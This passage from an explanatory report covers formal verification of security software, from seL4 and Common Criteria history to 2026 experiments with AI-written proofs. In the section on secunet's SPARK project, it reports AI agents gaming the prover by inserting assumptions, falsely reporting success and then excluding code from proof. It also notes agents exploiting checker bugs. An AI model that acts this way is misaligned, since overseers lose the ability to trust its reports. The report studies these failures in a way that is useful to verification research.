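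The strict definition, under which any two runs with the same commands must look the same, still holds when runs are removed, because removing runs cannot create a pair that differs. But it requires the specification to settle every visible choice in advance, which Jaeger and Hardin consider impractical. Even then, the proof does not cover leaks through timing unless the specification includes time. For example, a program can send the correct reply after a short wait if a password is below some guess and after a long wait otherwise. By changing the guess, an attacker can halve the range of possible passwords each time.

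### What a proof depends on

A proof is about a mathematical model, and it cannot establish that a box in a pumping station behaves like that model. In *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) group the assumptions that connect the two by who could act on them. The owner can enforce some, such as that the cabinet is locked. Others concern the attacker's abilities, for example that the agent can only send messages. The rest concern the world, for example that the processor adds correctly.

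**The specification.** A specification can be wrong, for example because someone typed 80 instead of 8, and a proof will then establish the wrong thing. It can also contradict itself, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Jaeger and Hardin wrote a B specification in which a number had to equal both 0 and 1, and they report that most tools for B would call it "100% proven". No program can meet such a specification, so the mistake shows up when someone tries to write one. But they warn that some levels of the Common Criteria require a formal security policy without a formally derived program, and a contradiction could go unnoticed at those levels. A developer can guard against this by giving one example, however trivial, that satisfies all the requirements.

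A malicious developer more often exploits gaps in the specification. Jaeger and Hardin describe a function that returns the first item of a list, with a specification that leaves the result for an empty list undefined. The developer makes the function return a secret in that case, and the proof is still valid. The gateway's specification defines what happens when *d* is zero or more. It must also define what happens when the agent sends a negative number, part of a message or an image.

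The proof covers the pressure setting but not the actual pressure in the pipes. If a worn sensor reads 6 bar when the true pressure is 10, the controller will keep pumping without ever issuing an illegal command. A mechanical relief valve would help with this failure, unlike further proofs about the gateway.

The induction covered only raise(*d*) because that was the only way to change the state. A second cable, a maintenance port or another program that can edit the stored limit would each add a way to change the state that the proof doesn't cover. An attacker with physical access may also be able to change a stored value directly by disturbing the circuits.

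**Compilers and proof tools.** A proof about source code applies to the running program only if the compiler translates the code correctly. Anderson's panel wanted compilers certified free of hidden "trap-doors", or their output checked independently. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, favours proofs about the compiled program. Such proofs remove the compiler from the trusted computing base, but a model of the processor and of the operating system's behaviour remains in it. Jaeger and Hardin report that researchers have also found contradictions in well-established proof tools. Three theorems that seemed obvious in the logic of B turned out not to follow from its rules, although people had built them into provers.

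**Hardware and side channels.** In most models of memory, a cell changes only when a program writes to it. Row-hammer attacks violate this assumption by accessing some cells so often that their neighbours change. Spectre, which became public in January 2018, exploits processors that execute instructions past a check before its result is available. A program that checks whether an index is within an array can therefore leave traces of data from outside the array in the processor's cache. Murray and van Oorschot point out that a proof that ignored this behaviour would still be correct about its model. They also describe a leak in seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel, through processor state that the model had left out.

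**The developer.** Most of these gaps can arise by accident, but a malicious developer can also use one deliberately to hide a backdoor in software delivered with a machine-checked proof. Anderson's panel wanted people with security clearances to write the critical code in a controlled environment, and a proof does not remove the need for that precaution.

An attacker can use the assumptions to decide where to look, since any successful attack on a proved system has to violate at least one of them. A large part of a proof's practical value is that an evaluator can do the same, spending less time on the proved code and more on the cabinet, the processor and the specification. This works only if the assumptions are written in a form people can read. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand the main theorem about seL4 well enough to teach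 it. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties proved, what they were proved about, and what is still taken on trust.

Proofs can also change the product. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted connections. Two researchers added a message to the protocol so that they could prove it secure with standard techniques. Their theorem does not apply to the original protocol, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the added message stops a real attack or only makes the proof easier. Researchers can also be tempted to complete a difficult proof by assuming a weaker attacker.

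### Rice's theorem

A regulator responsible for two hundred pumping stations cannot have a program that correctly decides, for every possible piece of gateway software, whether it is safe. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs compute, as opposed to how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

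Suppose such a checker existed for gateways. For any program *X*, a gateway could first run *X* to the end and then tell the pump to add 100 bar. This gateway is unsafe if *X* stops and safe if *X* runs forever, because then it never sends anything. The checker could therefore determine whether *X* ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs, so the checker cannot exist.

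The theorem applies only to a single method that must always answer and always be right. It still allows a proof that one particular gateway is safe, like the induction above, and a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". Donaldson describes automatic tools that never miss a violation of the property they check but sometimes raise false alarms about correct programs. A regulator could use such a tool and refuse every gateway it cannot clear, and makers would learn to write simpler gateways. The regulator can also require the maker to supply a proof, because a proof checker only has to confirm that each step is valid.

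Rice's theorem also applies only to programs with unlimited memory. Any real device has a finite number of states, so in principle a computer could examine them all. The faulty one-byte gateway has nine allowed values of *c* and 256 of *d*, or 2,304 cases, and in 36 of them the program accepts a command that it should drop. But a device with one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. Donaldson notes that the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components, and that the methods for limiting this growth work well on some systems and hardly at all on others. This is a further reason to keep the gateway small.

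### Two proved components

Suppose the water company adds a second agent with its own gateway, identical to the first and with the same correct proof. Both gateways connect to the same pump, which starts at 0. Each agent sends raise(8). Each gateway calculates that 0 + 8 is within the limit and forwards the command, and the pump goes to 16 bar.

Both proofs are still valid, but each assumes that nothing else changes the setting, and installing the second gateway made that assumption false for the first. *Open Systems in TLA*, a 1990s paper on specifying systems that interact with their surroundings, makes this dependence part of a component's specification, which guarantees something only as long as the environment satisfies an assumption. Anyone who combines two components then has to show that each one meets the other's assumptions. *Composing Specifications*, from the same decade, treats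 the claim that the components together implement the specification of the whole system as a theorem that needs its own proof. For the pumping station, that theorem would be false until the two gateways shared one record of the setting and handled one command at a time.

The assumptions can also be circular. The gateway may be correct only if the controller applies each command exactly once, and the controller may do that only if the gateway sends well-formed messages. When each guarantee is that something never happens, engineers can often resolve this by induction over time. They show that neither component can be the first to fail, which implies that neither ever fails.

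Operations that each work as specified can be insecure in combination, even inside a single device. Jaeger and Hardin describe a known flaw in PKCS#11, a standard interface to devices that store cryptographic keys and must never reveal them. One operation exports a key in encrypted form so that another device can import it, and a different operation decrypts messages. A customer can export a secret key encrypted under a second key, then have the device decrypt the result with that second key, which reveals the secret key. This works because the device handles both encrypted keys and encrypted messages as strings of bytes. A model that treats them as different types of object cannot express this sequence of calls, so one can prove in it that no sequence reveals a key.

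## Systems taken to the highest levels: their size, cost and fate

Engineers began trying to prove operating systems secure in the 1970s. They usually concentrated on the kernel, the core program that allocates memory, processor time and devices to all other programs, because a reference monitor must be in the kernel to ensure that no program can bypass it. Most early projects took far longer than planned, and some never finished.

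| Project | What it was | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| PSOS | Operating system designed at SRI for eventual proof | After seven years its developers still called it only "potentially secure" |
| UCLA kernel | Kernel for running Unix securely on a small computer | Developers verified 35–40% of it and stopped |
| Autodin II | Military data network built around a secure kernel | Gained certification two and a half years late; the Department of Defense cancelled it in 1982 |
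| SCOMP | Honeywell system with about 20,000 lines of trusted code | Reached A1 in 1985; Honeywell sold fewer than 30 |
| VAX security kernel | Digital product of almost 50,000 statements | Digital cancelled it before sale |
| Blacker | Devices to secure the US Defense Data Network | Reached A1 in 1991, after five years of evaluation |

Proofs fell behind at System Development Corporation, a contractor on Autodin II, because its programmers could not understand the formal specifications and the company had mathematicians write them separately. The programmers finished first, having changed the design along the way, and the mathematicians ended up deriving the specification from the code. Such a specification describes whatever the program does, including its mistakes. For Blacker, the company taught the programmers the notation and had the mathematicians check the design documents and the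 code. They still wrote and proved a typical specification about three times before they got the level of detail right.

The A1 class required a proof only about the design, so neither A1 rating rested on a proof about code. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who built theorem provers, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof" in 1985. They especially distrusted projects in which one team wrote the program and an unrelated team wrote the specification. Peter Neumann, who worked on PSOS, thought design proofs were a sensible place to start. He argued that a product goes through several versions before anyone can prove all of it, and that a proof about code is worthless if the specification is wrong. Trying to prove the design at least exposes its flaws early.

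The Department of Defense could not have obtained many code proofs. Engineers did verify the code of one program, the Encrypted Packet Interface, which had just over 4,000 lines. An estimate based on that project was that a trained specialist could verify two to six lines per working day, and fewer than 200 people had the training. At that speed, verifying the VAX kernel's code would have taken roughly 40 to 110 person-years.

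### Digital's VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, conceived its kernel in 1981 and built it for class A1. The kernel let several operating systems share one VAX computer, each running as if it were alone on the machine, so an office could keep secret and unclassified work separate on the same computer.

A feasibility study in 1982 was favourable, and a prototype ran by 1984, but full field tests at outside sites began only in late 1989. The tests went well, and the engineers were confident of an A1 rating. They had not finished the formal specification, which would have run to more than 12,000 lines, and they admitted that they had never properly integrated the proof work with the programming. Digital cancelled the product in 1990, so nobody knows whether it would have earned the rating.

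Steven Lipner, the manager who made the decision, gave commercial reasons. The VAX model that the kernel ran on was by then slow and expensive compared with Digital's newer ones. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, and prospective customers complained. American export controls on B3 and A1 systems would have obstructed sales even to NATO allies. Above all, the kernel was for time-sharing, where many people use one large computer, and customers had largely moved to workstations. Digital could have fixed most of this, but Lipner did not believe that sales would ever repay the cost. Decades later, he said that "nobody wanted a system that secure" in a talk reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *#RSAC*.

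Honeywell's experience supports Lipner's view that there were too few buyers, though some of his colleagues disagreed and, as a manager, he had an interest in defending the cancellation. SCOMP never broke even. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, and the company gave up the formal work.

Government departments asked for systems certified to the highest levels, but repeatedly waived the requirement when a cheaper and newer product was available. Each waiver made sense to the department that granted it, but together the waivers left the makers with few customers to share the cost, which raised prices and led to more waivers.

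### Windows 2000 at EAL4

Microsoft sought certification for Windows 2000, a product that millions of people already used. SAIC, an American laboratory, finished the evaluation in October 2002, and NIAP recorded the result as EAL4 with an added requirement for systematic repair of flaws.

Jonathan Shapiro, an operating-system security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thought Windows's EAL4 certificate confirmed how insecure Windows was. He argued in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that an assurance level means nothing until the buyer knows which requirements the laboratory checked. Microsoft had chosen the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and protects against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to break in. The profile explicitly excludes determined attacks by hostile and well-funded attackers, and it does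 not fully address malicious developers or administrators.

Shapiro took this to mean that customers should keep the computer off the internet, avoid email and install software only from developers they trusted completely. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) quotes a further condition, which allows networked use only if the whole network is under a single management and follows the same constraints. Few Windows machines were used under these conditions. The same profile would be useless for the pumping-station gateway, whose specification treats the agent as an attacker.

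The edition of the Common Criteria in force in 2002 required evaluators to examine part of the source code at EAL4, and Microsoft (2002) described SAIC's testing as taking place "at the source-code level". Shapiro therefore went too far in writing that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all. Green Hills Software (2008), which makes a competing operating system, also went too far in saying that EAL4+ does not require examination of the source code. Still, Windows 2000 had tens of millions of lines of code, and examining a sample gives little assurance about the rest.

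The wording of the standards was part of the problem. The profile describes its environment as one of "moderate" risk, which sounds reassuring. Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, called this a form of "grade inflation" and said that people in the Common Criteria community modestly exaggerated what each level achieved because they feared assurance would seem impossibly difficult. Shapiro added that the National Security Agency (NSA) had seen no need to publish guidelines for higher-level evaluations because nobody was asking for them.

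Shapiro conceded that no better standard profile for operating systems existed, and that commercial Unix systems and Linux met no stronger requirements. He was also building an alternative, a research system called EROS, and predicted that it would eventually reach EAL7, but it never did. According to sec-certs' *Microsoft Windows 2000 Professional, Server, and Advanced Server with SP3 and Q326886*, the Windows certificate stayed valid until September 2012, two years after Microsoft ended support for the product.

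### INTEGRITY-178B, a separation kernel

SAIC also evaluated INTEGRITY-178B, Green Hills Software's operating system for aircraft and other equipment with built-in computers. INTEGRITY-178B is a separation kernel, a design that John Rushby proposed in 1981. A separation kernel divides one computer into partitions and gives each its own memory, devices and share of processor time. Programs in different partitions can communicate only through channels listed in a configuration file. Ideally, the partitions behave like separate computers connected only by those channels.

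The gateway's maker could put the program that reads the agent's messages in one partition, the limit check in another, and the connection to the pump controller in a third. The configuration would let the message reader send to the check and the check send to the controller, with no direct channel from the reader to the controller. Message readers are complicated and often have bugs. If the agent took over the reader with a malformed message, every command would still have to pass the 8-bar check.

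NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008) covers only one version of the software, running on one model of processor on one model of circuit board. The product has no file system, command prompt or user logins. Device drivers, the programs that operate hardware such as network ports, either run inside the partitions or fall outside the evaluation.

Evaluators scrutinized Integrity OS far more intensely than Windows 2000. Evaluation of the source code began in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *Integrity OS awarded first high-robustness evaluation* (2008), and SAIC finished in April 2008. SAIC ran all of Green Hills' automated tests, which exercised every instruction and every branch of the code. An NSA team then used its own tools to attack the system until August 2008, and concluded that it could resist attackers with high attack potential. The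 evaluators had to devise much of their method during the evaluation because the standard method covered only levels up to EAL4.

Green Hills advertises the result as EAL6+, which gives a fair idea of the depth of the evaluation. Officially, though, the product satisfies no assurance level and has no EAL6 certificate, because the US government's profile for separation kernels combined standard requirements with about twenty of its own. The product met a separate grade called "High Robustness".

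The evaluation included a formal proof of the security policy, but the proof was about a model of the kernel. It therefore does not show that "every line of kernel code has been mathematically analyzed", which is what David Kleidermacher of Green Hills told VITA Technologies it meant.

The security claim depends on assumptions about the programs in the partitions. Two programs with no channel between them can sometimes still signal to each other, for example when one keeps a shared resource busy and the other detects the delay. Engineers call this a covert channel. INTEGRITY-178B can remove most covert channels and slow down the others, with some loss of performance, but the certificate assumes that programs are trustworthy enough, given the data they can reach, not to exploit those that remain. An operator could hardly make that assumption about an untrusted AI model. The remaining channels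 matter a great deal if a partition holds secrets, but little for a pressure gateway, because the agent cannot move the pump by signalling to another partition.

SAIC completed an evaluation of another version in January 2011, according to a later NIAP validation report. The NSA retired the profile that year, reasoning that conformance alone did not give enough confidence in the larger system around the kernel. Green Hills Software's *Security-Critical Overview* describes the company's operating system as the "first and only" one certified against the profile.

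### seL4: from specification to binary

seL4 is a kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. A team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed the first proof of its code in 2009, after some 20 person-years of work on the proof. The result was about 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 for every line of C. Roughly nine of the 20 years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse.

The kernel manages memory, processor time and messages between programs, and leaves file systems, networking and most device drivers to ordinary programs on top. The team described it at four levels:

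- The abstract specification states what each request to the kernel does, for example that a message reaches the program waiting for it. It leaves some choices open, such as which program runs next.
- The executable specification settles those choices and fixes the data structures.
- The C code is what programmers wrote and maintain.
- The binary is the sequence of processor instructions that the compiler makes from the C code.

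The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the code does only what the abstract specification allows. An overflow like the one in the faulty gateway would have made the second proof fail. The team later extended the proof to the binary, using a tool that compares the compiled instructions with the C code, one function at a time, and proves that they agree. If the compiler mistranslates a function, the comparison fails, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

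A kernel can match its specification exactly and still be insecure, because the specification itself could let any program read anything. seL4's security proofs therefore concern its capabilities, which are tokens that a program must hold to use a piece of memory or send a message. The integrity theorem, from 2011, states that a program can change only the data its capabilities allow. If the program that talks to the agent has no capability for the memory holding the 8-bar limit, and no way to get one, it cannot change the limit, whatever instructions it runs.

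The confidentiality theorem followed in 2013. It is a form of noninterference, meaning that information cannot flow from one partition to another unless the capabilities permit it. Refinement can destroy such a property, as with the gateway that leaked a PIN through its choice of error message. The team avoided the problem by rewriting the abstract specification so that it left no such choices open. Jaeger and Hardin had considered this impractical in general, but it was feasible for a kernel of this size. The theorem applies to seL4 configured as a separation kernel with a fixed schedule for the partitions, and it does not cover leaks through timing.

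The first proof also assumed that about 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct, and that the processor's caches were handled correctly. It covered only one processor core, and it assumed that the hardware works as modelled and that no device bypasses the kernel to write directly to memory. The security theorems also assume that whoever builds the system distributes the capabilities correctly. They cover only the kernel, so a gateway program with the one-byte overflow, running on seL4, would still accept "raise by 250" and burst the pipes.

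Unlike Digital's kernel, seL4 went into use. Its developers publish the code and proofs free of charge, and engineers have used it in cars, aircraft, critical infrastructure and defence systems, including an unmanned helicopter in a trial for DARPA, the US defence research agency. CSIRO, the Australian science agency that had absorbed the team, stopped funding the work in 2021, and a foundation of companies and universities now looks after the kernel.

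### How seL4's proofs relate to certification

EAL7 requires proofs only down to the design, and the seL4 project points out that its own continue through the code to the binary.

But proof counts only towards the development requirements. Even 200,000 lines of it contribute little to the requirements on testing, life cycle, user guidance and vulnerability analysis. A laboratory would also need a Security Target for a particular product, and a kernel is only one component of a product. The project therefore claims only a "large boost" towards the development requirements.

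Safety standards require less mathematics. ISO 26262, the standard for cars, recommends formal verification for its two highest risk classes but does not require it. Its definition is so loose that testing a program against a formally written specification would count as formal verification. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Many of these concern whether requirements are accurate, consistent and traceable, which proofs can help show. A supplement on formal methods requires developers to justify every assumption, and another covers the tools they use. The seL4 project believes that its proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, could meet the rules for tools, but knows of nobody who has taken it through the qualification process for an aircraft.

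A maker who builds on seL4 therefore has far better evidence about the kernel than any certification scheme requires, but still has to produce nearly all of the other paperwork.

### Smart cards and data diodes at EAL7

The French smart-card industry adopted formal proof for a commercial reason. Gemalto used Coq, a proof assistant developed in France, to model and prove the security functions of a Java Card system, the software that lets several small applications share one card without reading each other's data. This is the product mentioned earlier, whose developers did all the formal work for EAL7 but settled for an EAL4+ certificate.

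Thales, which bought Gemalto in 2019, obtained an EAL6 certificate in 2022 for a later Java Card system and then one at EAL7, the highest level, according to CEA-List's *Towards the formal certification of security products*. CEA-List, a French public research institute, supplied the tools. Its engineers extended Frama-C, a program for analysing C code, to take a general security property and work out what must hold at each line of the code for the property to be true. This produces tens of thousands of small proof tasks, which the tools handle largely automatically. Like the seL4 team, Thales had proofs about the code itself. CEA-List gives no figure for the effort, and as a supplier describing a satisfied customer, it had little reason to dwell on difficulties.

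Data diodes, which let information flow only one way, have reached EAL7 because there is almost nothing to prove about them. In a typical design, an optical fibre has a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other, so the receiving end cannot transmit. Tenix in Australia and Fox-IT in the Netherlands both had such devices certified at EAL7. A power station can use one to send readings to an office network without letting anyone in the office send commands back. The pumping station could send its logs out through a diode, but it could not receive the agent's commands through the same one.

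The smart cards and the diodes have a narrow job, and the property that matters can be stated in a sentence or two. They also rarely change, and their buyers (banks, governments, operators of critical plant) pay for assurance or demand it. The gateway also has a narrow job and a short specification, but its maker doesn't have a card company's sales and, so far, has no customer who insists on EAL7.

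### Cost per line

The seL4 team spent 20 person-years on 8,700 lines, or about two lines a day at 220 working days a year. Excluding the nine person-years spent on tools, the rate was 3.6 lines a day. Specialists in the 1980s managed two to six, so by this measure 25 years of research had not increased speed, although the work was not equal. The seL4 team proved that code written in C, a difficult language to reason about, matches a complete description of what the kernel should do.

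At $200,000 per person-year, the first seL4 proof cost $4 million, or about $460 a line. At the same rate, a gateway of 2,000 lines would need 4.6 person-years, or just under $1 million. It could need much less, because the seL4 figure includes the tools and effort probably grows faster than size. If effort grows with the square of the size, the gateway needs about one person-year. Windows is far too large to verify this way, since its 30 million lines would take 69,000 person-years at seL4's rate and about 240 million under the square rule. All these figures are based on proofs written largely by hand, before AI began to do much of that work.

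None of them includes the cost of certification, which is much less well documented. INTEGRITY-178B took about three years from the start of the source-code evaluation, and Blacker took five, but we can't calculate the cost from these durations without knowing how many people were working and what they charged.

### Successes, failures and missing records

These cases show that a team can prove 8,700 lines of C correct down to the binary and that a company can get a Java Card system through EAL7. They also give an order of magnitude for the costs. However, the seL4 team consisted of leading researchers who designed the kernel with its proof in mind, so an ordinary company verifying code it had already written should expect to pay more.

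The publicly documented systems are a poor guide to the chance of success, because certification bodies publish lists of products that passed, while a maker who gives up halfway usually leaves no public record. The individual verdicts in an evaluation also end up positive. When SAIC's evaluators gave INTEGRITY-178B a "fail" on some item, they told Green Hills what to fix and repeated the work, and the published report contains only the final passes. The VAX kernel is an exception because its engineers wrote a retrospective after the cancellation, and the failures of the 1970s are known largely because the government had paid for the projects.

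It would therefore be a mistake to count the six early projects as two successes out of six, or seL4 and the Thales card as two out of two. The number of makers that set out for EAL6 or EAL7 and stopped is unknown. Certification bodies could fill much of this gap by publishing how many applications they receive at each level and how many are withdrawn by the applicants.

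## Experiments with proofs written by AI

People wrote almost all the proofs described so far, at a rate of a few lines of verified code a day. Language models, the AI systems that produce text and code, are much faster. Anthropic reports that its model Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, 65 times as many as the first proof of seL4.

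Proof writing suits language models because a wrong proof does little harm. The proof checker returns an error message and the model tries again, a thousand times if necessary, whereas a lawyer has to find a plausible mistake in a contract that a model drafts. With a sound checker, nobody needs to trust the agent or know which model wrote the proof. Suppose an agent tries to prove that the gateway with the one-byte overflow matches its design. The checker will reject every attempt because the claim is false when the setting is 7 and the command is raise(250), so the agent has to correct the code or give up.

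Programmers also have a new reason to want proofs. Gavran (2026) points out in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that when AI agents write a program, no person fully understands it, so its owners need another reason to trust it.

Early in 2026, the gains from AI were still moderate. Lean (2026), the project behind the proof assistant of the same name, describes how the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified part of Move, a programming language for blockchain contracts. With Claude's help, 39,000 lines took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled the routine cases, but Sergey had to supply the new ideas. Experiments later in the year were much larger.

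### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, published the largest of these experiments in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). They started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software, running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each library in the project has one or more entry points, small test programs that pass an input to the library's code.

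The team automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude then proved that the properties the fuzzer had checked only on the inputs it tried hold for every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into their code). This rules out buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of an area of memory. Attackers often use buffer overflows to take over computers. While working on the proofs, Claude also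 found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and it prepared fixes. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. A gateway could forward a command for 26 bar and still satisfy the no-crash property. Ruling out wrong answers requires specifying the right ones. The team did this for the Linux kernel's zlib code, which Claude proved correct against RFC 1950, the published standard for that compression format.

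The proofs are about programs compiled for RISC-V processors, running in a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. Most PCs and servers have x86 processors, and compiling the same library for x86 produces a different binary. If a bank uses libexpat on an x86 server, the proof is good evidence about the library's logic, but it doesn't cover the binary the bank runs.

Eight days later the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published a result for x86, an instruction set that is harder to model than RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof about one complete program, including the standard C library built into it, from the moment Linux starts the process. The proof concerns the binary, so it does not depend on the compiler. Leip presents the work as a first step towards a reusable method in which experts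 guide the AI models.

Sources disagree on the length of Anthropic's proofs. OpenNET and Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, report about 180 million lines of Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, while Keles reports a billion. OpenNET also reports about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions. If that is typical, 239 binaries would need about 143 million lines, which makes 180 million much more plausible than a billion.

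### Signal's messaging code

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that had spent four weeks working on the library behind the messaging app Signal. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes the agents' proofs of the core cryptographic protections, which extend to the machine instructions. Proving these protections is more ambitious than proving that the software won't crash, because someone first has to define secure messaging mathematically. Human experts decided what the agents should prove.

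The theorem about Signal covers only a small test program built from the library's code for one-to-one conversations, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). It leaves out group chats, the Android and iOS apps, side channels and key generation, according to VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026). The theorem would therefore still be true if a phone generated predictable keys that let an eavesdropper read every message.

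The agents found no new flaws in the code, which could mean that the code is good or that the specification is too weak to reveal flaws. DeepMind tested the second possibility by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the library. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that both times the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. Two bugs are a small sample, but the test rules out a specification that any program would satisfy.

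### Defects that passed every proof

The best record of what proofs miss comes from a smaller experiment at secunet, a German security company. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof. The software has almost 78,000 lines, including one module written by a person. The tool GNATprove broke the claims about the program into 49,280 proof obligations, small logical statements that must all be true, and automatic solvers proved all of them.

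GNATprove showed that the code computes the correct result for several older algorithms, such as the AES cipher. For the newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, and for all the network protocols, it showed only that the code has no run-time errors such as overflows.

Verification missed two mistakes. One was in the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote logins. The agent had to combine four pieces of data to make each encryption key, and it swapped two of them. GNATprove did not report the error because nobody had specified the order. When Philipp connected the program to OpenSSH, an independent implementation of the same standard, the opening handshake succeeded because it doesn't use these keys, but the first encrypted packet failed. If the agent's program had been running at both ends, both would have made the same mistake and the connection would have worked.

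The other mistake was in FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key. The agent always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest version of the method. Only the official test values for the larger versions revealed the mistake. The proofs also did not cover timing leaks, so Philipp looked for them with measuring tools.

The agents also cheated. When one could not prove some obligations, it inserted instructions telling GNATprove to assume them, then reported success. After Philipp noticed and banned this, the agent began excluding parts of the code from the proof. An automatic ban on exclusions would not have worked, because some code, such as the code that handles network connections, has to be excluded.

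Philipp supervised the work on three of the modules for about 16 hours and paid €150 to use the models. The work on FrodoKEM took Philipp about six hours, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving but calls the figure illustrative because it rests on this one comparison.

### When AI writes the specification

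In both of Philipp's examples, the proof was correct, but the specification omitted the requirement that the code broke. An obvious remedy is to have the AI write a better specification. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how well that works. They built a formal specification, a corrected program and a proof for each of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. They then asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to solve the problems.

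About a quarter of the solutions that passed every hidden test were wrong for some input. When Ma and colleagues gave the model a correct formal specification, its success rate rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. The rate did not improve when the model had to write its own specification and prove its code against it, and only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit.

The most common fault was a specification that covered only part of the required behaviour. In one of the 500 problems, the frame around a chart cut off some of the data. A correct specification requires every point to lie inside the frame and each side of the frame to touch a point. Without the second requirement, a program could draw a frame far too large for the data and still be proved to meet the specification.

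SWE-Proof also leaves a gap, because its proofs are mostly about translations of the original Python programs into other languages. Ma and colleagues tested each translation against the original on at least 100,000 generated inputs, but this doesn't prove that the two always behave the same way.

Other studies have found similar rates. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), by two employees of the verification company Runtime Verification, collects several. In one, an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the translations as well formed, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original. In another, researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the appendix of a well-known paper on the method Etcd uses. That specification had little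 to do with Etcd's own code.

Tolmach and Klaus also show how a model can make a false statement provable without anyone noticing. The statement was that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51, when the right answer is 45. When the model translated the statement, it declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the assumption was contradictory and the false statement became a theorem.

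### Errors in the proof tools

An agent rewarded for passing a checker may pass by exploiting a bug in the checker. The core of a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq is small, which limits this risk. Verifiers such as GNATprove depend on solvers, which are large programs that change often. Anyone can confirm that an attack found by a solver works, but there is nothing to check when a solver reports that no attack exists.

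In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) makes solvers record their reasoning step by step so that a small checker can confirm each step. AI agents wrote the checkers and the proofs that the checkers are sound, about 132,000 lines in all. The checkers confirmed the solver's answers to all 3,726 queries that Verus, a verifier for the Rust language, sent it for 20 pieces of software. The software was the project's own, so the rate could be lower for other people's code. The work also exposed errors in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, including the solver z3, which Verus and GNATprove both use.

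Philipp's agents made serious mistakes that their own tests did not reveal. They left the code that displays a checker's verdict outside the theorem, so a checker deliberately altered to print "verified" whenever it rejected a proof still passed verification. One specification failed four of its six independent reviews, although the automatic validation reported complete success each time. In the fourth review, the reviewer constructed a false claim that the whole system accepted.

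Philipp then planted faults. The verified checkers rejected every false proof. The ordinary scripts around them, which were supposed to protect the specifications and catch hidden assumptions and empty tests, let 14 of 17 faults through. After Philipp repaired the scripts, they stopped all 17, but he made the repairs for exactly those faults.

The software that a proved program depends on can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a version of zlib verified in Lean. According to the extract quoted on jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs found no memory errors in the proved code. The fuzzer did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs and that the proofs did not cover.

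### The dispute over large systems

Anthropic's researchers conclude that formal verification is no longer impractical for most real software. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI can automate the proofs, developers may be able to prove that whole classes of security flaws are absent instead of racing to patch them one at a time.

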